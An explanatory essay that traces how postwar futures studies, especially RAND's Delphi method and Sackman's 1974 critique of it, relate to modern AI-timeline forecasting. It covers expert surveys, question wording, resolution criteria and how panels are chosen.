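# What Postwar Futures Studies Left to AI Forecasting

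## Who built futures studies and AI forecasting, and how the two connect

Futures studies is the organised study of possible, probable and desirable futures. It developed after the Second World War, first in American military research and then in companies, ministries and universities, and in its heyday many people called it futurology. Its best-known methods are the Delphi panel and the scenario. In a Delphi panel, researchers question experts separately and anonymously over several rounds, and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. A scenario describes a connected series of events that might happen, though not necessarily the one its writer thinks most likely.

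AI forecasting is much younger than futures studies. Since the mid-2010s, a handful of small organisations have tried to estimate when AI will reach certain levels of ability, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work. They survey researchers, run public forecasting platforms, model the growth of computing power and write scenarios.

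The RAND Corporation of Santa Monica, California, has worked in both futures studies and AI forecasting, but the record only partly supports the conclusion that the second field descends from the first.

### RAND and the first futures institutes

RAND began shortly after the Second World War as a joint project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its researchers had to advise on a kind of war that nobody had fought. Dayé (2020), in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, describes two gaps in what American planners knew. They could not tell how much nuclear physics the Soviet Union had mastered, or whether captured German science had helped it. They also lacked a theory for this new kind of war. After reading about Hiroshima in the newspaper, the strategist Bernard Brodie reportedly told his wife that everything he had written was obsolete.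 Lacking both data and theory, RAND's researchers turned to expert judgement and looked for orderly ways to collect it.

In the Mathematics Division, the work that led to Delphi started with experiments on expert prediction between 1947 and 1951. In one, described by Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey in 1962, experts revised their estimates of bomb numbers over several rounds. The Social Science Division preferred political games, which it ran from 1954 to 1956, with teams of experts playing the governments in an invented crisis. Helmer, an émigré philosopher and mathematician, also wanted a theoretical justification for using opinion as evidence, and he published one with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in 1959. Dalkey became the group's experimenter. His *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported that answers that start far apart usually converge over successive rounds.

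Theodore Gordon, an aerospace engineer who worked with Helmer, writes in *The Delphi Method* that RAND's thinkers had few forecasting methods in the early 1960s beyond simulation games and "genius forecasting", which meant asking one expert or one panel. In panels that met in person, high-ranking and loud members had too much influence. Gordon also recalls a little-known project that combined the tips of horse-racing handicappers, who made good test subjects because anyone could check their forecasts within 24 hours. The study that made Delphi famous, Gordon and Helmer's 1964 *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, had no such check because its 82 panellists, among them the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, dated developments up to the year 2000 and beyond.

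Accounts of when Delphi began differ by more than a decade. Gordon dates it to the early 1960s, the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* says Helmer developed it in the late 1950s, and RAND's 1974 review puts its origin in the late 1940s. The difference is mostly in what counts as the start. Researchers asked experts in rounds from the first experiments, but the method became public only in 1964.

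Helmer declared in 1967 that a general theory of prediction would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry". Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, quotes this boast and contrasts it with Delphi's actual method, the systematic collection of intuitions.

Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who wrote *On Thermonuclear War*, helped found the Hudson Institute in 1961. There he turned the scenario from nuclear crises to the general future of society, most visibly in *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener. By then the demand for forecasts had spread well beyond the Air Force. Andersson compares this to the spread of programme budgeting from Robert McNamara's Defense Department to the civilian administration. In 1964 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked the sociologist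 Daniel Bell to set up a working group on the next twenty-five years of American society, and Kahn joined it alongside Margaret Mead and Samuel Huntington. According to the dissertation *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, scenario planning moved from thermonuclear defence into corporate planning in the late 1960s.

Two of Delphi's developers left to serve this wider market. Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968 and brought the method there. Gordon founded a consultancy, the Futures Group, in 1971.

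European futurists had their own institutes and often their own aims. Ossip Flechtheim, who coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s while in exile in the United States, saw it as systematic utopian reflection and had little interest in prediction. Andersson uses "futures studies" only for this critical strand and calls the RAND tradition "forecasting". The term is more useful for a comparison with AI forecasting if it covers both, although some of the people it then includes rejected prediction altogether.

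### Sackman's assessment and the loss of standing

A systematic attack on Delphi came late, from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report to the Air Force, Harold Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies from a literature of several hundred titles. He had found almost no serious criticism to build on, so he judged Delphi by the standards that the American Psychological Association and similar bodies set for questionnaires and for experiments on people.

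Delphi did badly by that standard. Sackman found vague questions, no repeatable way of choosing the experts, and considerable evidence that lay people often gave the same answers as experts. He thought the consensus owed much to group suggestion. The most serious criticism, for a forecasting method, was that Delphi researchers did not tie their questions to outcomes that anyone could verify independently, which left the accuracy of the answers "necessarily suspect". Sackman advised institutions, companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles, methods and main uses, though he allowed that it might be valuable as an informal exercise to stimulate thought.

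Sackman acknowledged in his report that he had not read all the applied studies or compared Delphi with rival techniques, and he described the claim that most Delphi results are invalid as suggested, not proven. Gordon replies that a Delphi panel is not a sample, so its results express the opinion of that particular group and do not predict what another panel would answer. This answers the complaints about sampling, but a planner who wants to know what will happen has limited use for the opinion of one unrepeatable group, and Sackman had objected precisely to presenting raw opinion as systematic prediction.

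Delphi's troubles were part of a wider decline. From the late 1960s, activists and scholars close to the peace and environmental movements attacked the forecasters as servants of the Cold War state. Officials' complaints were more practical. In West Germany, the Centre Berlin for Futures Research, founded in 1968, received two million marks to improve planning in the federal administration. Its researchers wrote in cybernetic jargon that civil servants could not follow, and assumed they could quantify ministerial decisions. Planners in the Chancellery came to doubt that the work had any practical use. The sponsors of a companion project, a computer model of Berlin meant to give early warning of social problems, withdrew their money between 1972 and 1974. The 1973 oil crisis also ended much of the interest in long-range planning.

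According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* entry, the name "futures studies" replaced "futurology" as repeated failed predictions tempered the ambition to build a mathematical science of the future.

Delphi easily survived Sackman's criticism, though largely in work other than forecasting. When Gordon searched a database of academic publications in September 2008, he found 105 items for "Delphi study", with health sciences by far the largest field. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe Delphi as a gold standard for eliciting expert opinion, most notably in medicine. When a panel defines back pain, its agreement is the product, and no later event will show it to be wrong, as one could with a predicted date for a Mars landing.

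### Median, interquartile range, calibration and Brier score

Sackman's complaint about outcomes depends on a difference between two kinds of figure. Suppose nine experts name the year in which some event will happen: 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2100. The median is the middle answer, 2040, and it would be the same if the last expert had said 2500. The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers, here 2035 to 2050. Delphi researchers commonly reported their results as a median and an interquartile range.

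Both figures describe the panel's answers. About half the experts put their best guess between 2035 and 2050, which does not mean that the event has an even chance of happening in those years. If the nine experts persuade each other to give answers between 2039 and 2041, the range shrinks, but the forecast may be no better. Andersson criticizes the 1964 study for treating convergence of opinion as accuracy of prediction.

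Calibration and the Brier score compare forecasts with outcomes, so they can be calculated only once outcomes are known. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

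Ten forecasts of 70%, seven of which come true, have an average Brier score of 0.21. They are perfectly calibrated, but they score only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50%, because a good forecaster must also tell likely events from unlikely ones. Judging a forecaster's calibration also requires many questions whose outcomes are known, since a single outcome can't settle it.

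### The AI forecasters and RAND's 2026 report

AI forecasting took this kind of scoring from the tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose best forecasters were mostly generalists with no special knowledge of the subject. The field's other methods are mostly surveys of AI researchers and projections of computing power. Five organisations appear repeatedly in the literature.

| Organisation | Began | Work in AI forecasting |
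|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Surveys AI researchers about when machines will reach stated levels of ability |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Runs a public website that collects, combines and scores forecasts |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Compiles data on computing power and AI performance and builds models from them |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Runs forecasting tournaments and a standing panel of AI experts |
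| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Models AI timelines; published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 |

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of such forecasts by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing AI forecasting has to Sackman's assessment. Sackman judged one method and wanted it stopped, whereas Sarma and colleagues survey all the main methods to advise people who must make decisions anyway. They do not endorse any date.

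Sarma and colleagues' first finding is that forecast dates for advanced AI have moved earlier. The median year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar survey a year later. The Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a less demanding definition. In a table of signals, they rate growth in computing power and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, but specific timeline predictions as low in robustness.

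The reason is the one Sackman gave. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet compute a Brier score for forecasts of its arrival. A good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to these forecasts. Sarma and colleagues add that independent researchers have not systematically replicated or stress-tested the most influential timeline models, and they ask for such testing. They also recommend treating AGI forecasts as defence planners treat scenarios, using them to prepare for several futures.

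Large language models wrote most of the report's text between October and December 2025 from outlines by the lead researcher, and the human authors checked, corrected and supplemented the drafts. The authors say that it is not a systematic review. The report is a good guide to what people in the field were discussing at the start of 2026, but how it was produced makes it a weaker guide to what they knew.

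### Telling descent from resemblance

Two fields may look alike because people in one learned from the other, or because people facing similar difficulties came up with similar methods. To show that one field descends from the other, we need a newer study that uses an older method under its original name, a citation, a person who brought a practice from one field to the other, or an institution that kept the practice going. The distinction matters when people in the newer field are accused of forgetting the older one, because the accusation assumes they once learned from it.

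The connection between futures studies and AI forecasting is easiest to trace for Delphi. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 review that found 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024, covering health care, manufacturing and the general development of the technology. They also mention a "Real-Time AI Delphi", in which generative AI models help the panel move towards consensus. The name resembles that of the Real Time Delphi run by the Millennium Project, an international futures network, whose panellists answer online and can revise their answers at any time. Gordon describes it in the same handbook chapter in which he recounts the events of 1964. Delphi has thus been in continuous use, but separately from the main work in AI forecasting. The dates that policymakers quote come from surveys, Metaculus and models of computing power, none of which use the Delphi method.

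RAND supplies a second link, but it is weaker than it looks. Its staff still run exercises in which participants face an invented crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a series of them about the day after AGI, which plainly resemble the political games of the 1950s. But working at the same institution does not prove that today's researchers know the earlier work. Sarma and colleagues include a history of AI forecasting as an appendix. It starts with Alan Turing in 1950 and continues with the computer scientist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both extrapolated from hardware. Its paragraph on Delphi cites two papers from 2025, and its reference list contains nothing by Helmer, Dalkey, Gordon or Sackman. Yet RAND had published an AI timeline of a sort sixty-two years earlier, when its 1964 panel considered, among other items, the prospect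 of computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence.

The omission deserves only limited weight because of how the authors drafted the text. Still, they thank twenty people for feedback, including Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known timeline model based on computing power, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. If any of them noticed that the older work was missing, the published history does not show it.

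Few people link the two fields. Kahn died in 1983 and Helmer in 2011, before any of the five AI organisations existed. The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, was a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute in 1990. The institute was a nanotechnology group, despite its name, so his stay there is not evidence that prediction markets came out of futures studies.

For most of the remaining similarities, there is no evidence yet that futures studies influenced AI forecasting. A survey that asks thousands of AI researchers one round of questions resembles the first round of a Delphi study, but its designers may not have drawn on Delphi. The criticisms are also similar. Sackman reported in 1974 that lay and expert answers were often indistinguishable. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose study of 95 AI timeline predictions Sarma and colleagues cite, reached the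 same conclusion about AI experts in 2015.

The two fields' similar circumstances would explain much of this. RAND's early researchers lacked data because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and they lacked a theory because the weapon was new. AI forecasters lack some of the most informative data because it belongs to the companies that build the systems, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may not yet have shared standards for what counts as evidence. People in that position tend to ask experts, even if they don't know Olaf Helmer's work.

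## Writing questions that events can settle

Sackman's complaint that nobody could check Delphi forecasts against outcomes started with the questions. He compared the usual Delphi item to an inkblot in the Rorschach test, in which a psychologist shows people a shapeless stain and asks what they see. Psychologists know from thousands of recorded answers that butterflies and dancing girls are among the popular ones, but they do not conclude that the stain is a butterfly. Sackman argued that Delphi researchers made that mistake when they treated the most popular date as accurate.

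Most items were a single sentence, and Sackman suspected that panellists gave them little thought. He timed himself answering a Bell Canada questionnaire on communication services in the home. He finished 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the study's director that he had no confidence in such answers.

### Seven readings of one question

Sackman made up a question to show how ambiguous a single sentence could be: when will "mass information utilities" become commonplace? The right date depends on what the respondent takes the phrase to mean.

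| Reading of "mass information utility" | Date |
|---|---|
| Mass-produced books | Sixteenth century |
| The telephone | Late nineteenth century |
| Radio | Early 1920s |
| Television | 1950s |
| Mass transmission of information by computer | Mid-1970s |
| Two-way computer services in the home | 1980s |
| The same services throughout the industrialised world | Twenty-first century |

Sackman admitted that the example was deliberately extreme, and no panellist in 1974 would have answered a question about the future with a date in Gutenberg's time. But an expert could reasonably have read the phrase in any of the last three ways, which give dates from the mid-1970s to the twenty-first century. If a panel's answers had spanned that period, the researcher could not have told whether the experts disagreed about technology or only about what the phrase meant. "Commonplace" would have caused more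 trouble, since it could mean one home in ten or nine in ten.

Sackman also counted widely scattered numbers as evidence of inkblots. This part of his argument is weaker, because answers can also scatter when people lack information, and rewording the question can't fix that. One of his examples comes from a 1938 study by the psychologist Douglas McGregor, who had people predict the membership of the American Communist Party in 1936. When they had no figures to go on, the middle half of their predictions ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When they had the true figures for earlier years, it ran from 33,000 to 38,000, and when they had figures five times too high, it ran from 160,000 to 180,000. The question had a definite answer, and the predictions differed because people didn't know how big the party was.

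### The automation questions of 1964

The real Delphi questions were less absurd than Sackman's invention, but many had the same fault. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked their automation panel to date the "widespread use of robot services", with refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection as examples. Panellists had to decide how many homes or cities made the use widespread, whether all three services had to arrive, and whether a dustcart with a mechanical arm counted as a robot. "Automated rapid transit" could mean one driverless line or most of the world's metros. It is hard to think of any event that would settle whether "education becoming a respectable leisure pastime" had happened.

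Gordon and Helmer wrote that many of their questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the specific date of a development that was bound to be gradual. They defended the ambiguity by arguing that precise wording often has to be legalistic, and that many respondents would find it repellent.

They reworded some items between rounds. At first they asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". In the next round they asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the round after that they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Between those last two rounds, the median moved from 1995 to 1990, and the interquartile range shrank from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

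It is unclear how much of this agreement came from the rewording. The panellists had also seen a summary of each other's answers, which tends to narrow the range anyway, and Gordon and Helmer could not show that rewording generally led to more agreement. The rewording also changed what was being asked. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth, so events could settle the new question without answering the original one.

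Without such a repair, whoever scores the forecast faces the same ambiguity. The forecaster Joseph Martino proposed checking the 1964 forecasts by asking a group of people what had happened, but Sackman dismissed this as opinion validating opinion. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) concludes that many of the predictions came true, but a friendly judge and a hostile one could still disagree in good faith about whether the robot prediction did.

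### Tasks and occupations in AI surveys

The best-known AI surveys use more careful definitions than the 1964 study, but differences in wording still change the answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in autumn 2023. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey of experts.

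Grace and colleagues asked about human-level performance in two ways. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as the point at which the same is true of every occupation. For both, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

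The forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour only by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is what high-level machine intelligence means here, they should be able to do every job, or be very close to it. Grace and colleagues calculated the dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year when the average reached 50%, rather than by taking the middle answer, as a Delphi median does.

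The gap also appeared in an earlier survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, reports that the 2016 forecast for full automation was 122 years away.

| Survey year | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
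| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they offer several possibilities. They told only the respondents asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain the gap only if the other respondents thought such a disruption quite likely. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

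Respondents may also have read the two questions differently, perhaps thinking of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs they named as the last to be automated give this limited support, because the largest group, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work rather than physical work, although AI researchers may simply overrate their own field. Or respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. This mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they write that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

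The form of the answer also matters, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the milestone was by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years away each was. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group. Because the survey assigned people to the two forms at random, the form probably caused the difference. Earlier surveys found an effect in the same direction. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, and their published date of 2047 combines two quite different answers.

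Survey answers changed less when the questions were narrower. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by one year on average, and eleven moved later. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for full automation by 48. Most of the specific tasks already had dates within ten years, so they had less room to move, but different parts of the same survey still give very different measures of how much opinion shifted that year.

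Similar dates can also mislead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, gives an even chance that by 2060 machines will be able to do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". The survey conducted in 2022 also gave an even chance by 2060, but its target was harder because machines had to do every task, and do it better and more cheaply than humans. If respondents took the definitions seriously, the two groups disagreed.

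Even perfectly consistent answers would be hard to score, because respondents estimated when milestones would become feasible. For the specific tasks, Grace and colleagues call a task feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A successful demonstration would prove that a task is feasible, but if no lab tries, nobody can show that it is not yet feasible.

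### Resolution criteria and what they cost

Forecasting platforms try to avoid this by writing resolution criteria in advance. These are the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Good criteria set a deadline, a threshold, a source of evidence and a procedure for unclear cases, and forecasters can read them before they answer.

According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus's resolution criteria for "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI rest on stated capability thresholds, some of them in robotics. Events can clearly prove a forecast wrong under these criteria, which is much harder when a respondent has only estimated when something will become feasible.

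Writing a question so that events can settle it narrows its target, as happened with Gordon and Helmer's IQ test. A system might pass every test on the list and still be unable to run a small office for a month. Forecasters who expect this will rightly give an early date for the question and a much later one for what they would call AGI, so quoting only the early date misreports their view.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, are appealing thresholds for forecasting questions because anyone can look up the scores. But according to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Test questions can also leak into training data, and developers may tune their systems to do well on popular tests. A question that depends on a benchmark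 score may therefore resolve years before AI systems have the ability its writer had in mind.

Sarma and colleagues favour tests with new questions every month and test sets under strict access controls. These would measure current systems better but make long-range forecasting harder. Someone who forecasts in 2026 what score a system will reach in 2035 needs to know what the test will contain in 2035, and they can't know that if the questions change every month.

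Even perfect criteria would not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they share a definition. As with McGregor's predictions of party membership, some of the disagreement is about what will happen rather than how terms are defined.

### From a vague wish to a question

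Forecasters have to decide what kind of event they want to date before they can write criteria for it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. A machine may be able to do something long before many people use it, and many people may use it before it changes how they live. Gordon and Helmer had faced part of this problem in 1964. Their chart of scientific breakthroughs included an item on the chemical control of heredity, which they reworded to cover "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)", and an item on personality-changing drugs, which required the drugs' use to be both widespread and socially accepted.

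Suppose a city council that plans care for old people wants to know when robots will do the housework. It could ask whether, before 1 January 2032, any robot will wash, dry, fold and put away a load of laundry in each of ten homes it has never been in, without human help or control. An independent tester could settle that. But a single robot that costs as much as a house could make the answer yes, which would tell the council little about its budget.

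The council could instead ask about social effect: will residents over 75 who live alone spend at least a quarter less time on housework in 2031 than in 2026, according to a survey that records how people spend their day? This is closer to what the council cares about, but housework time could also fall because more people hire cleaners or order cooked meals, so a yes would not show that robots were responsible.

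For a care budget, deployment is the best thing to ask about. The council might ask whether at least 10% of households with a member over 75 will report in its 2031 household survey that a robot did both laundry and washing-up in their home during the previous week. The council then has to decide what counts. Rented machines do, but a robot vacuum cleaner does not, because it does neither job. A machine that a worker steers from another building is a harder case. It should count for this purpose because it would still save the council a home visit, although it would have failed the test of capability. If the council cancels the survey, the question is void.

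The resulting question is dull and narrow. It leaves out help with washing and dressing, so the council will need at least one more. Given what Grace and colleagues found, the council should also ask some forecasters for the probability by 2031 and others for the year by which the probability reaches 10%, then compare the answers.

### Judging someone else's question

Most people meet forecasts whose questions they did not write. A few tests will find most of the faults.

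- Find the exact wording, including any instructions and earlier questions that respondents saw. A summary is not good enough, even from a careful source.
- Try to argue that the event has already happened. If a stubborn reader could make a decent case, some of the forecasters may have had a different event in mind.
- Describe an outcome in which the event has half happened, and have two people apply the criteria to it separately. If they disagree, so will the judges.
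- Work out what evidence would establish that the event had not happened by the deadline. For many questions about what is feasible or possible, there is none.
- Check who decides, and whether the survey, benchmark or organisation that supplies the evidence is likely to last until then.
- Imagine that the question resolves yes and nothing you care about has changed. If that is easy to imagine, the forecast may be very accurate and still be of little use to you.

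## Choosing whom to ask

A council that has settled on a question about household robots still has to decide who should answer it. It could ask robotics engineers, who know the machines, care managers, who know the homes, or people who know little about either but have a good record of forecasting. RAND's researchers chose specialists, and Olaf Helmer had a philosophical argument for doing so.

### The case for expert judgement

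In the 1950s, many philosophers of science thought that scientists explain and predict events in the same way, by deriving them from general laws and a description of the circumstances. Astronomers, for example, use the same equations to explain last year's eclipse and predict next year's. If this were the only sound way to predict, nobody could make a scientific forecast about automation or nuclear war, because we have no such laws for either.

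Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, agreed that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, but denied this for the inexact ones. They counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact (RAND edition, 1960). An experienced doctor may correctly predict a patient's relapse without being able to derive it from any law. Helmer and Rescher concluded that such fields could use methods designed for prediction, including the systematic use of expert judgement. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, count tacit and personal knowledge among the foundations of Helmer's argument. If experts know more than they can write down, a planner who wants that knowledge has to ask them.

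Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, turned this into advice for planners. They should consult experts when they must choose between courses of action and no theory can predict the consequences. Experts have extensive background knowledge and a trained sense of which parts of it matter. Planners need several because experts disagree and relying on one would be rash.

The argument gives good reason to think that judgement can be evidence, but it does not show that a particular specialist's judgement about the future is good. Medicine is a favourable example because a doctor soon learns whether the patient relapsed. Helmer and Rescher saw the difficulty and counted people as predictive experts only if their predictions had been comparatively successful in the long run. Nobody on the 1964 panel could have had such a record for forecasts reaching to 2000.

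### How the early panels picked people

Brown called the selection of experts "an intricate problem" and suggested judging them by their status among their peers, their years of experience, their access to relevant information and their own opinion of their competence. She did not include their past forecasts.

The engineering company TRW chose 27 technologists from all its working groups and asked each to list technical events that were likely within 20 years and might affect his own group's products. Together they listed about 400 events. They knew the products best, but they also had the most reason to think those products important.

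RAND also tried letting experts rate themselves. Brown describes panellists looking through all the questions and rating each from 1 to 4, with 1 for those they felt most competent to answer. The scale was relative, so even someone who knew little about the whole subject would have given some questions a 1. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg used such ratings to compute a group's consensus in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (1964).

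Later tests of self-rating were mostly discouraging. In 1969 Dalkey asked people for almanac-type facts, and those who rated themselves more knowledgeable were no more accurate than the whole group. In another study that year, Dalkey, Brown and Samuel Cochran did get better group estimates from self-ratings, but only when the two subgroups each had at least seven people and their ratings did not overlap. Sackman suspected that they chose these conditions after seeing the data. Robert Campbell, who had graduate students forecast economic indicators for his 1966 dissertation, found essentially no correlation between confidence and accuracy.

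According to Sackman, directors were tempted to invite people they knew and people their acquaintances recommended. This was quick and brought fewer refusals, and a few famous names would attract the other panelists. It also tended to produce panels of people who thought alike.

### Sackman's objections

Sackman's case against the experts rests on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

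Sackman first objected that Delphi researchers did not define "expert". He found no study that listed each panellist's training and experience against an objective standard, or that matched panellists' skills to the questions. Many questions would have required a command of economics, public policy, psychology, law and several technologies at once, and he compared the panels to the blind men examining an elephant.

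He also objected that a panel was not a sample of any population. A researcher who draws people at random from a known group can estimate what the others would have said and how far off that estimate might be. A director who invites acquaintances can't make either estimate, and dropouts add to the problem. Joseph Martino put the usual response to a first questionnaire at 50% or less, and one study got 19%. In the Bell Canada study, Michael Bedford found that dropouts were considerably more critical of the study than those who stayed. The final round of a Delphi may therefore overrepresent people who like the questionnaire.

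The third claim was that laymen often gave the same answers as experts. Bedford had compared 26 experts with 25 housewives and found remarkably few differences. Sackman had his graduate students put the events from the 1964 study in order, and the typical student's order correlated at about 0.70 with the experts', where 1 means an identical order. In a 1950 study by Abraham Kaplan and colleagues, 26 people made predictions about 152 social and technological events. The better-informed half were right 56% of the time and the others 50%.

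These results do not fully support Sackman's conclusion that the emphasis on experts was probably misplaced. Bedford's study and the classroom exercise measured agreement, so they cannot show whether laymen were as accurate as experts. The students also answered about six years after the panel. Where researchers did measure accuracy, knowledge seemed to help a little. Campbell's more experienced group beat the less experienced one in 20 comparisons, lost in 10 and tied in two. Sackman called such differences marginal because they were not statistically significant, but studies this small could easily miss a useful advantage. The evidence gives more support to his claim that Delphi's advocates had not shown that experts forecast substantially better.

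His timings suggest another explanation for the similar answers. He spent about 19 seconds on each of the 207 Bell Canada items he answered. On two other Delphi questionnaires, he averaged about a minute per item when he wrote few comments and two minutes when he wrote many. Experts who spend 19 seconds on an item can hardly use the knowledge they were invited for. If experts and laymen both give their first impressions, their answers may look alike even though the experts could have done better with more time.

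Sackman's last claim was that specialists have an interest in promoting their field and so tend to expect large developments early. He did not think they were being dishonest. Burt Nanus and colleagues, who had surveyed 56 eminent panellists about international computer systems, admitted that their panel was probably biased in this way.

His worst example came from a series in *The New Yorker*. The consultancy Arthur D. Little had used Delphi to help the American government choose a safe limit for asbestos in workplace air. According to the articles, the panels consisted largely of people from the asbestos industry and its medical experts. On the health panel, only Irving Selikoff had never been a paid consultant to the industry or received its support for his research. Selikoff asked why anyone was guessing when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown the effect. Here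 the industry had an interest in making a danger look small, so a panel's bias depends on what its members stand to gain.

### Inviting every published author

The surveys by Grace and colleagues answer Sackman's first two objections better than any Delphi panel he examined. They define an expert as someone who published at a leading AI venue in a given year. The definition is crude, but anyone can apply it and get the same list of names.

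| Survey year | Whose authors they invited | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two machine learning conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | The same two conferences | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Five AI conferences and one journal | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% |

A large number of answers does not make up for a low response rate. If half of the 2023 respondents held some opinion, they would make up 7.5% of the people invited. The opinion's true share would be 7.5% if none of the other 85% shared it, and 92.5% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires knowing something about the people who did not answer.

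In 2016 the surveyors compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied, looking at citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, and concluded that these traits could not have caused a large bias. In 2023 they offered $50 for a completed survey and revealed little about its content in the invitation, so that strong feelings about AI would have less effect on who took part. They checked for response bias and reported no significant signs of it. These precautions are sensible, but a researcher's citation count is weak evidence of whether that person expects AGI soon.

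Averaging the respondents' probability curves, as Grace and colleagues do, hides how far people disagree. If three people put the chance of a milestone by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%. The curves are gamma distributions, which always approach 100% over time, so they cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come.

The method does little to answer Sackman's other objections. A survey of AI researchers alone cannot show whether outsiders would have answered differently, or whether enthusiasm for the field affected the dates they gave. Publishing a paper on machine learning is also a weak qualification for forecasting the automation of every occupation, which depends on what the work of people such as surgeons and truck drivers involves.

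### A standing panel with outsiders for comparison

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, a panel known as LEAP that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and planned to survey every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts, and the institute put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

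According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second LEAP survey. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Superforecasters are people chosen for their very accurate results in forecasting tournaments. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The public group consists largely of keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

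Murphy and colleagues sought prominent people, the ones policymakers would be most likely to consult. This approach applies Brown's test of standing among peers, and it brings back the sampling problem that Grace and colleagues had reduced. LEAP's medians describe a few hundred well-known people and can't be generalized to everyone who works on AI, even with a margin of error. They may still be enough for a minister who wants to know what such people think.

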